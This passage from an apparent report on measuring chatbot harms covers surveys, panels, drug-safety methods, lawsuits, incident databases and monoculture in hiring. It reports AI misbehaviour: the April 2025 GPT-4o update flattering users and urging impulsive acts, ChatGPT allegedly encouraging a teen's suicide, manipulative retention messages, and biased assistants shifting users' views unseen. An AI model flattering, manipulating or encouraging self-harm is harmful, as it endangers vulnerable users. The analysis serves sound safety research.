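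Small classifier errors matter a great deal for conditions this rare, as OpenAI acknowledges. If 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that detects 90 per cent of them finds 630. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other users, it adds about 1,000 false cases, and the estimate is 0.16 per cent instead of 0.07. If it wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000, it adds about 100, and the estimate is almost exactly right. Few validation exercises are large enough to distinguish between those two error rates.

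OpenAI used what it learned to change the model and its testing. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses to signs of emotional reliance by about 80 per cent in real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new tests for emotional reliance and mental health that the company added to its standard pre-release checks. Testers can therefore learn from logs which warning behaviours to look for. But the 80 per cent figure measures the drop in replies that broke OpenAI's own guidelines, and the company did not report whether users became less reliant on ChatGPT. OpenAI also warned that later measurements may not be directly comparable, because its definitions and methods will change.

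### One survey, several explanations

Surveys can provide some of the information that logs lack, because researchers can ask people about their health. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. About 10 per cent used AI at least once a day. Of these daily users, 32.0 per cent had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9 per cent of the other respondents.

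After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and other background differences, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of such symptoms (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). From a starting rate of 26 per cent, that corresponds to an increase to about 31 per cent. The link held after adjustment for social media use. It was found for personal use, but use for work or school was not significantly associated with symptoms.

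Among daily users, heavier use was not associated with more symptoms of depression. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher on a 27-point depression scale than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. If AI use caused depression, heavier use might be expected to do more harm, but the two estimates are too uncertain to rule out that pattern.

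Perlis and colleagues collected all their data at one time. Such a cross-section cannot separate the effects of AI use from selection, the tendency of certain people to become users. In an invented group of 10,000 adults, 1,000 use AI daily. Of these daily users, 320 are depressed, as are 2,340 of the other 9,000 adults. These numbers would arise if 26 per cent of each group had been depressed to begin with and AI had then made another 60 of the daily users depressed. They would also arise if AI had no effect on mood, but 12 per cent of depressed people and 9 per cent of everyone else had taken up daily use.

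Both histories would produce the same survey data, so a larger sample would not help tell them apart. Perlis and colleagues say that their results fit either direction of causation equally well, or neither. In the last case, a third factor could explain both. Losing a job, for example, could make a person depressed and also leave more time for chatting.

The link between AI use and depressive symptoms may also depend on who is surveyed and what they use AI for. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, how often students used AI overall was not associated with depressive symptoms. Students who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, and those who used it to search for information had slightly fewer. Students who used it for writing help or programming also had more symptoms, which does not match the American results on work and school.

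### Following the same people for a year

A panel is a survey that returns to the same people, so researchers can see what changed first. In the simplest analysis, they predict each person's loneliness at the next survey from the current one:

later loneliness = a + b × current loneliness + c × current chatbot use.

If c is positive, people who use chatbots more become lonelier than people who started out equally lonely but use them less. This comparison is fairer than one made at a single point in time, because someone who was already lonely when she started using a chatbot no longer counts as evidence that chatbots cause loneliness. A second equation predicts later chatbot use from current loneliness.

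In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) looked for effects in both directions. They followed 2,149 people (PsyPost, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). The participants lived in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and answered four surveys over a year (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*).

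The answer depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, it did not predict a significant decline, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Because these findings come from different measures, they are weak evidence for the vicious circle they would otherwise suggest, in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become lonelier. Chatbots may affect passing feelings of isolation without affecting deeper connections, or the stable measure may change too slowly to show a small effect within a year.

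Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, but some of the press was less careful. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) asked whether talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely, and its answer was "a pretty clear no".

A panel reduces the problem of selection but does not remove it. A failing marriage could lead a man to confide in a chatbot and, months later when his wife leaves, to become lonely. Folk and Dunn also tracked major life events, which could help researchers account for a separation, but a questionnaire may miss a marriage that is only beginning to fail. And if chatbots affect people within days, researchers who survey them months apart can get the order of chatbot use and loneliness wrong.

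PsyPost describes Folk and Dunn's theory that easy conversations with AI may replace more rewarding ones with people. The randomised evidence on loneliness is mixed. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the kind of chatbot they assigned, while a two-week break from AI slightly reduced loneliness.

### Linking logs to outcomes

If researchers linked users' logs to their survey answers, they could check whether the warning behaviours they find in conversations precede any decline in health. *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health* links the two on a small scale, joining users' answers about their mental health to records of how often and how long they had used an app with an AI therapist over nearly 17 months. The study used an exact record of use instead of relying on people's memory, but it surveyed them only once, so it cannot show whether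 heavy use or poor health came first.

*Long-term Measurements* warns about using a model to estimate a user's loneliness or depression from text instead of surveying the user. Unless researchers validate these scores properly, they are only weak approximations that may not hold in other contexts. The paper calls for data that combine long-term conversations with measurements of the people who took part.

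Most of the necessary logs belong to the companies whose products are being studied. Tamkin and colleagues admit that competition gives companies a reason not to publish usage data, even when doing so would serve the public. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for releasing unflattering figures, and researchers at both companies published their classifiers' instructions so that others can use them on other conversations. But outsiders still cannot check the figures against the original conversations. Public collections of chatbot conversations are a poor substitute. When Tamkin and colleagues compared two of them with Claude's traffic, one contained many requests for image-generation prompts and the other contained more attempts to test the model's limits.

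A company could ask a random sample of users for permission to survey them every few months, and let independent researchers compare the answers with their conversation logs. The users who are doing worst might be the least likely to reply, so the researchers would also have to find out what happened to those who stopped answering.

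## Case reports, court cases and incident databases

People who stop answering surveys sometimes turn up in a clinic, a news story or a lawsuit. One such case is little evidence of how often a product harms its users, but new hazards are often discovered through such cases. Drug regulators have used this kind of evidence for decades, and their methods help in judging how strong the evidence from chatbot cases is.

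### How drug regulators use single cases

In December 1961, the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote a letter to *The Lancet*. He had seen severe malformations in babies whose mothers had taken the sedative thalidomide, and he asked whether other readers had seen them too. Many countries later set up systems to collect spontaneous reports, in which doctors and patients describe harm they suspect a drug has caused.

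Regulators search these reports for a signal, meaning a drug and a symptom that appear together unusually often. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio,

[a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)],

where a is the number of reports about the drug that mention the symptom, and b is the number that do not. The letters c and d stand for the same counts for all other drugs.

Suppose regulators hold 2,000 reports about a new sleeping pill, and 40 of them (2 per cent) mention hallucinations. Of 200,000 reports about other drugs, 1,000 (0.5 per cent) mention hallucinations. The ratio of these percentages is 4, and analysts often look into ratios above 2. But this ratio does not measure risk. If a newspaper story prompted another 40 patients to report hallucinations, the ratio would rise to nearly 8, although the pill was no more dangerous.

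To estimate the risk that a drug causes a symptom, regulators need to know how many people took the drug and how often the symptom occurs anyway. For chatbots, both numbers can be very large. If 800 million ChatGPT users died by suicide at roughly the world's average rate, about 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be 72,000 suicides among them each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of these people would have talked to ChatGPT in their last days, so a count of suicides among recent users cannot show that it caused any of them.

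The details of a case can be better evidence than the number of cases. Doctors ask whether the symptom began after the patient started the drug, stopped when the patient gave it up, and returned when the patient tried it again. If they still suspect the drug, researchers compare its users with similar people who did not take it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI went through a faster version of this process when an update to GPT-4o, one of its models, made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

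The cause was the model's training. OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write responses, rating them with several reward signals, and making highly rated responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

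Before the release, OpenAI put the update through its usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI learned about this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing about flattery, because no launch test tracked it |
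| Expert spot checks | How the model feels to talk to | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | These users seemed to like it |

OpenAI also red-teams its most advanced models and risky new products, but does not say whether it red-teamed this update. Some testers were uneasy about the update's tone and style, but none explicitly named flattery as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these testers' impressions and released the update because users had liked it, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

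OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model's behaviour was a problem. That night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its launch checks and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to announce small updates; it had not announced this one. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Kirk and colleagues drew the same lesson from their four-week trial of warm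 chatbots.

In drug-safety terms, OpenAI had user reports and a signal within two days. Withdrawing the update also tested whether it had caused the problem, and the older version gave more balanced responses. But OpenAI's posts describe the model's behaviour and do not estimate how many of its 500 million weekly users acted on bad advice or became more distressed. Estimating that would have required a follow-up study that asked users.

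The episode is evidence that OpenAI tested for the wrong things and overruled the people who noticed a problem. Flattery is visible in a single session, and some of the testers partly identified it. The episode is weaker evidence that testing before release cannot catch such problems, although people often cite it as proof of this.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, about two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025.

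Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the Raines' side, sets out their main allegations, which are that ChatGPT validated and encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, helped him plan his death and gave him detailed instructions in his final hours. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they are suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They also allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

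On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post, "Helping people when they need it most", listing safeguards it hoped to improve. It acknowledged there that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer. Red teams could find that weakness by testing longer sessions.

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and said that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that Adam had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that ChatGPT had pointed him to crisis services and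 people he trusted, and that he had told it he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to OpenAI. OpenAI also argued that any cause lay at least partly in his "misuse" of ChatGPT, a much-criticized passage that Futurism quotes.

Each side accuses the other of leaving out important facts. OpenAI told PolitiFact that the lawsuit quotes selected portions of the chats. The company submitted full transcripts to the court under seal, so the public cannot read them. The Raines' lawyer, J. Eli Wade-Scott, replied that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to and had given him "a last pep talk".

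OpenAI's count of 100 referrals is weaker evidence than it sounds because it leaves out timing, as in Dutta and Kandala's example of crisis-line mentions. A chatbot could refer a user to help 100 times and still give him instructions on the last night. OpenAI's point about earlier risk factors is stronger, because Adam might have died without ChatGPT. The Raines' point about instructions does not depend on whether he would have, since a reviewer would fail such a reply whatever happened next.

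### From one lawsuit to dozens

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raines' case with 11 others, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a judge took charge of them. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026).

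At the start of December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by proving that its design was defective, without proving that OpenAI was careless. Earlier rulings on social media differ. National Law Review contrasts a California court that considered Facebook more like a service with a federal court that examined whether individual features of such platforms were products.

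Some of the claims concern harm that builds up over time. In their petition to group the cases, the plaintiffs say ChatGPT made users dependent through a combination of its memory of intimate details, human-like manner, flattery, efforts to prolong conversations and constant availability. A reviewer looking for bad answers could not mark any of these features as a failure.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family's suit alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and raised dark existential ideas unprompted. His father counted 32 uses of "flourishing" and its Greek equivalent, "eudaimonia", in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). Most reviewers would pass a conversation about Stoic philosophy,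 but not the later exchange the family describes, in which Mathias asked whether he should kill himself and the chatbot carried on the conversation and romanticised death.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. The states mainly accuse the company of claiming without good reason that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This approach may suit harms that are hard to trace to one user, because a state can challenge the safety claim without proving what caused a particular death. The states mention damage to critical thinking, though most of their examples involve physical harm.

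Lawsuits can also give researchers evidence that companies have not published voluntarily. The plaintiffs expect OpenAI to hand over terabytes of data and its employees to testify under oath. But a court decides whether ChatGPT caused one person's death, not whether chatbots raise the suicide rate, and the evidence may stay sealed if the parties settle. Lawyers choose cases they think they can win, so the plaintiffs are not typical even of people who were harmed.

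### Delusions

Some of the suits accuse ChatGPT of encouraging delusions, and Moore and colleagues (2026) have studied transcripts of users with delusions. Unlike surveys, such transcripts can show how a chatbot responded as someone's beliefs became stranger. Transcripts alone cannot establish that the responses made anyone ill, because users who stayed well may have received the same ones.

A case-control study would supply the missing comparison. Researchers would start with people who became delusional (the cases), find similar chatbot users who did not (the controls), and compare their earlier conversations. Suppose the chatbot had often endorsed implausible beliefs for 60 of 100 cases and 40 of 100 controls. The odds of such endorsement were 60 to 40 among the cases and 40 to 60 among the controls, so the odds ratio is

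(60 / 40) / (40 / 60) = 2.25.

For a rare illness, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so users who received such endorsement would be a little more than twice as likely to become delusional.

A case-control study suits rare harms because researchers begin with people who have already suffered them. With percentages like these, a study of 200 people would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A randomised trial of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people could need more than 1.5 million participants. But a case-control study gives weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. A person in the early stages of psychosis may voice more implausible beliefs and so give the chatbot more to agree with, even if its agreement does not affect the illness. Researchers would have to compare conversations from before the first symptoms, and only the companies hold the logs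 they would need for the controls.

### Compulsive use

The best-known cases of compulsive use come from users' own descriptions. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) summarises a study that Karen Shen and colleagues presented at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. They analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they might be. They compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict with other parts of life and relapse after an attempt to stop.

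Users followed three main patterns: some lost themselves in role play and fantasy worlds, some treated the chatbot as a close friend or partner, and some could not stop asking it questions. Users said that they felt anxious when they tried to quit and that their use damaged their work, studies or relationships. One wrote that they had repeatedly deleted the app but reinstalled it every time.

The researchers blame loneliness and agreeable chatbots, but also deliberate design. Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, warns users who try to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love we shared". A red team could quickly find this warning if it tested the account settings as well as the conversation.

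Because the researchers selected people who already suspected they were addicted, the posts cannot show how common addiction is. They are most useful for suggesting what to measure. A survey on chatbot addiction might easily have asked about romance but not about asking the chatbot endless questions, because few people would expect looking up information to become a compulsion.

### Grief after an update

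Changing a chatbot can hurt people who have become attached to the old version. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two major updates. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less flattering than its predecessor.

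In the 30 days after the Replika update, the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent. After GPT-5 arrived, it rose from 20 to 33 per cent in posts about ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20 per cent of the Replika posts that expressed this kind of loss, and 15 per cent of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

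These results are stronger evidence of cause than the posts about addiction, because the updates reached users who had not chosen them and the mood changed straight afterwards. However, the share of posts that are negative does not show how many users were upset. Suppose a forum usually has 1,000 posts a month, 130 of them negative. If upset users add another 400 negative posts, the negative share rises from 13 to 38 per cent, whether those posts come from 400 people or from 40 people posting ten times each. De Freitas also points out that Reddit users are probably heavier users than most, and that the researchers classified words and did not assess anyone clinically.

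No test of a conversation could have found this harm, because it came from the company's decision to stop offering a certain kind of conversation. A less flattering model may be safer for new users but still distress people who relied on the old one, so a developer needs to plan how it withdraws a model as well as how it releases one.

### Whether this amounts to addiction or attachment

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such accounts. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, Dupré (2026) reports that a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* links extensive chatbot use to severe outcomes, including "addiction-like attachment" and suicidal acts. The article's headline makes the stronger claim that chatbots appear to be causing serious harm. By contrast, a 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that the evidence falls short of showing true attachment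 or addiction.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about the labels "addiction" and "attachment". AI addiction is not a clinical diagnosis, and people use "I'm addicted" loosely, for instance about a television series. To establish addiction, researchers would need to interview heavy users, check whether they had tried and failed to cut down, and see whether the problem persisted for months. Psychological attachment also requires more than missing something, such as turning to it for safety when distressed.

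Someone who loses sleep or stops seeing friends is worse off whether or not the behaviour qualifies as an addiction. The posts are good evidence that some people have these problems, but not of how many do or what the chatbot contributed.

### What incident databases record

Incident databases collect cases so that people can look for patterns across them. The AI Incident Database covers alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system played a part. It takes submissions from the public, and its editors group news articles and other reports about the same event into one numbered incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically scans news stories. It records incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which AI plausibly could have.

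These collections are useful for recognising that a failure has happened before, but much less useful for measuring trends, because the number of entries depends on how many journalists cover AI as well as on how often AI does harm. They also cannot be used to calculate rates of harm, since nobody records how many people used each system without trouble.

An event is easiest to record if it has a date, a victim and a witness. The attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 had all three. The OECD's definition of an incident also covers a series of events, so a harm that builds up slowly would qualify in principle. In practice, for such a harm to be recorded, someone has to notice it, connect it with an AI system and persuade a journalist to report it.

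An incident database would probably include the man with the grievance against his former employer only if he attacked someone and a reporter learned about his chats. It might include the hotels' agents if a competition authority brought a case. It would be unlikely to include the radiologists who can no longer read a difficult scan, because no one can name the day they lost the skill.

A reporting system closer to the one for drugs would help with the first of these cases. Doctors could report a patient's decline without waiting for a death or a news story. They would need to record how long and how often the patient had used the chatbot, what else had gone wrong, and whether the patient improved after stopping. They would also need to record the dates of use, because OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year and the flattering version lasted only a few days. A report that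 named only "ChatGPT" could not be matched to the version responsible. Even a good form would not help the school-leavers who all received the same degree advice, because each received a sensible answer and has nothing to report.

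## Many outputs compared: harm to a population from acceptable answers

Researchers could find the harm in the school-leavers' degree advice only by comparing many answers, often from several models, or by comparing large groups of people who received them. Answers that are acceptable one by one can harm a population in four ways. A slight influence on each person can add up over millions of people, answers can become too alike, many decision-makers can make the same mistake, and advice that suits one person can fail when everybody follows it.

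### A slight push on many people

Suppose ten million undecided voters ask a chatbot to explain a ballot proposal. The summary is accurate and covers both sides, so a reviewer who read it would pass it, but it makes the case in favour slightly better than the case against. Without the summary, 50 per cent would have voted yes, and with it 51 per cent do. That adds 100,000 yes votes and removes as many no votes, so the margin changes by 200,000.

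Chance alone would typically move the yes vote by only about 1,600, so the push matters a great deal. Yet most trials would miss it. With the same sample-size formula as for rare harms, the number of people needed in each arm to detect a rise from 50 to 51 per cent is

n = 7.84 × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.51 × 0.49] / 0.01² ≈ 39,000.

With 1,000 people in each arm, researchers could reliably detect only a shift of about 6 points.

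The formula also applies to outputs. If one version of a chatbot favours the proposal in 51 per cent of its summaries and another in 50 per cent, testers need about 39,000 summaries from each to detect the difference. Generating them is much cheaper than recruiting 78,000 people, but it would show only that one version favours the proposal more often, not that this sways voters.

Researchers have found effects in smaller samples by making the assistant's bias stronger. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set to argue for one side. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and in a survey afterwards.

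Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found similar results in two further experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The suggestions also shifted attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, perhaps because people who finish a suggested sentence partly persuade themselves.

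The two papers share several authors, so an independent replication would still be useful. The researchers also biased the assistants on purpose and surveyed people after a single writing task, so their results show that such influence is possible, not that ordinary assistants are changing public opinion. A changed opinion is not harmful in itself, although people may reasonably object to an influence they cannot see.

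A small bias repeated across many conversations shifts a population's views only if its effects point the same way, last, and aren't offset by equal influence from newspapers, friends or rival chatbots. Claims about scale often don't show that these conditions hold. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, for example, argues that a small but systematic bias can influence how people see one another once billions of daily interactions spread it. Akbulut and colleagues were more careful in their manipulation study, treating small harms to participants only as an indicator of a possible larger harm to society.

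*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates how writing assistants may also change readers' impressions of the writer. Suppose thousands of residents use the same assistant to write to their council about a road scheme, and it makes each letter a little milder. Every letter is polite and clear, but the councillors underestimate how angry people are.

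### Answers that grow alike

Homogenisation is a loss of variety across the outputs or choices of many people who use the same or similar models. In an early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. A third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help.

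Individual stories by writers who could get five ideas from an AI scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness (suitability for readers and publishers) than stories by unaided writers. The least inventive writers gained the most, and the most inventive gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They calculated cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. On a scale of 0 to 100, access to one AI idea made a story 0.87 points more similar to the rest of its group, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range covered by the unaided stories. When writers could choose from five ideas, the increase was still 0.72 points.

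Doshi and Hauser call this a social dilemma because each writer is better off using AI, while readers as a group have a narrower range of stories to choose from. They measured the benefit to individual stories and the loss of variety, but not whether anyone who read the whole collection enjoyed it less.

In that experiment, all the ideas came from one model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined whether different models also produce similar answers. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions from real users and collected 50 answers per question from each model. In 79 per cent of model-question pairs, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same family wrote an identical motto for a social media page, and models from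 two different companies used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case, although a customer would have accepted any one of these texts.

### How much likeness is too much

Similarity scores mean little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to different questions as their baseline, and these have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher because they share a subject.

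*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, using answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them were above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, which used a setting meant to increase variety. So the similarity is real, but much of what the original comparison measured came from answering the same question. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its comparison is not a matched baseline.

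Counting ideas is easier to interpret than measuring angles between lists of numbers. If pᵢ is the share of answers that contain idea i, the effective number of ideas is

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If a chatbot recommends three degree subjects equally often, its effective number of subjects is 3. If it recommends nursing 90 per cent of the time and ten other subjects 1 per cent of the time each, its effective number is only 1.7, although it has recommended eleven subjects.

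When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers included a river. Among answers that offered just one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the lack of variety may come from the models themselves or from the human writing they reflect.

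Human answers to the same questions would settle this, but they are becoming hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid volunteers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett that did include a human comparison and found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. That comparison is better evidence of homogenisation than a high similarity score alone.

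Testers also need to decide whose answers to pool, because the variety a population sees depends on the chatbots' market shares as well as on the models. Suppose each of ten chatbots always recommends one degree subject, and no two recommend the same one. Each chatbot has an effective number of 1, but a population that uses them equally has an effective number of 10. If nine people in ten use the same chatbot and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, the population's number falls to about 1.7.

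### Five employers and one model

Many decision-makers can also rely on the same model, or on models that make the same errors. Researchers call this monoculture, after the farming practice of growing only one crop, which lets a single disease destroy the whole harvest.

Suppose five employers each reject half of the same 1,000 applicants. If they judge independently, the chance that all five reject a particular person is 0.5⁵, or 3.1 per cent, so about 31 people get no interview anywhere. If they share one model and want the same kind of worker, they all reject the same 500 people. Each employer interviews 500 people in both cases, so an auditor who checked one employer at a time would see no difference.

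Before chatbots became common, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Picking on the Same Person* that machine-learning systems built from shared components can repeatedly give the same people bad outcomes.

Employers could try to avoid the problem by buying models from different companies. Kim and colleagues tested how much that would help. They counted how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the answers matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had guessed among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for guessing.

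Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, their remaining mistakes become more alike. However, comparing them with random guessing makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two students who had never met would give matching wrong answers more than a third of the time.

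Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers had chosen at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would have been rejected by all 20. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent were. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job and rightly rejected.

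### Who gets rejected everywhere

The exclusion matters more if it falls on particular groups. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examined ten openly available models, each in two versions. The base version is trained only to predict text, while the post-trained version is trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

In each test, a model had to choose which of two invented applicants to call for an interview. The researchers kept one applicant fixed and made eight versions of the other, changing only the name, to suggest race and gender, and the graduation date, to suggest age. They used ten pairs of applicants for each of 76 occupations. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so each version appeared ten times in first place and ten times in second. That came to 121,600 decisions per model.

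Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more than half the time. If the models had decided by tossing coins, they would have excluded about 0.2 per cent of applicants. The base models excluded 5.6 per cent, and the post-trained ones excluded 17.3 per cent.

The rise occurred mainly because post-trained models agreed more about qualifications, which is partly what employers want. But eight of the ten models had also become less favourable to older applicants. The post-trained models shut out 20.1 per cent of applicants over 45, compared with 14.5 per cent of those under 35.

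Employers discriminated long before they had language models. In a large study of real US employers that Bone and colleagues cite, the call-back rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants, but the gap varied widely between employers. An applicant whom one employer treated unfairly could try another. If all employers used models with the same bias, the applicant would face that bias at every one of them.

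This experiment shows what could happen if employers let such models decide, not what is happening in the labour market. The profiles were short lists of skills and past jobs, and real employers may use a model only to help a recruiter.

### When errors stop cancelling out

Shared errors also make averages less reliable. Suppose 1,000 homeowners in a city ask a chatbot what their homes are worth. Its valuations are typically off by 5 per cent, which any reviewer would accept. If the errors were independent, the overestimates and underestimates would mostly cancel, and the average valuation would typically be off by only 0.16 per cent.

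If the errors have a correlation of r with one another, n valuations carry only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, which is a weak correlation, 1,000 valuations are worth about ten. The average is then typically off by 1.6 per cent, ten times as much as before. More valuations hardly help, because even a million are worth no more than ten.

Using the same model for many judgments can cause harm wherever people rely on a crowd to correct individual mistakes. A bank that checks a valuation against a hundred similar ones may take their agreement as confirmation, even though the same model produced them all.

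### A better algorithm and worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can reduce social welfare even if it decides better than the people it replaces, which is the standard defence for using one. This can happen even when there is no unusual event and the algorithm treats nobody unfairly.

In their model, two firms choose in random order from the same candidates, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. A firm can rank candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm available to both firms. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

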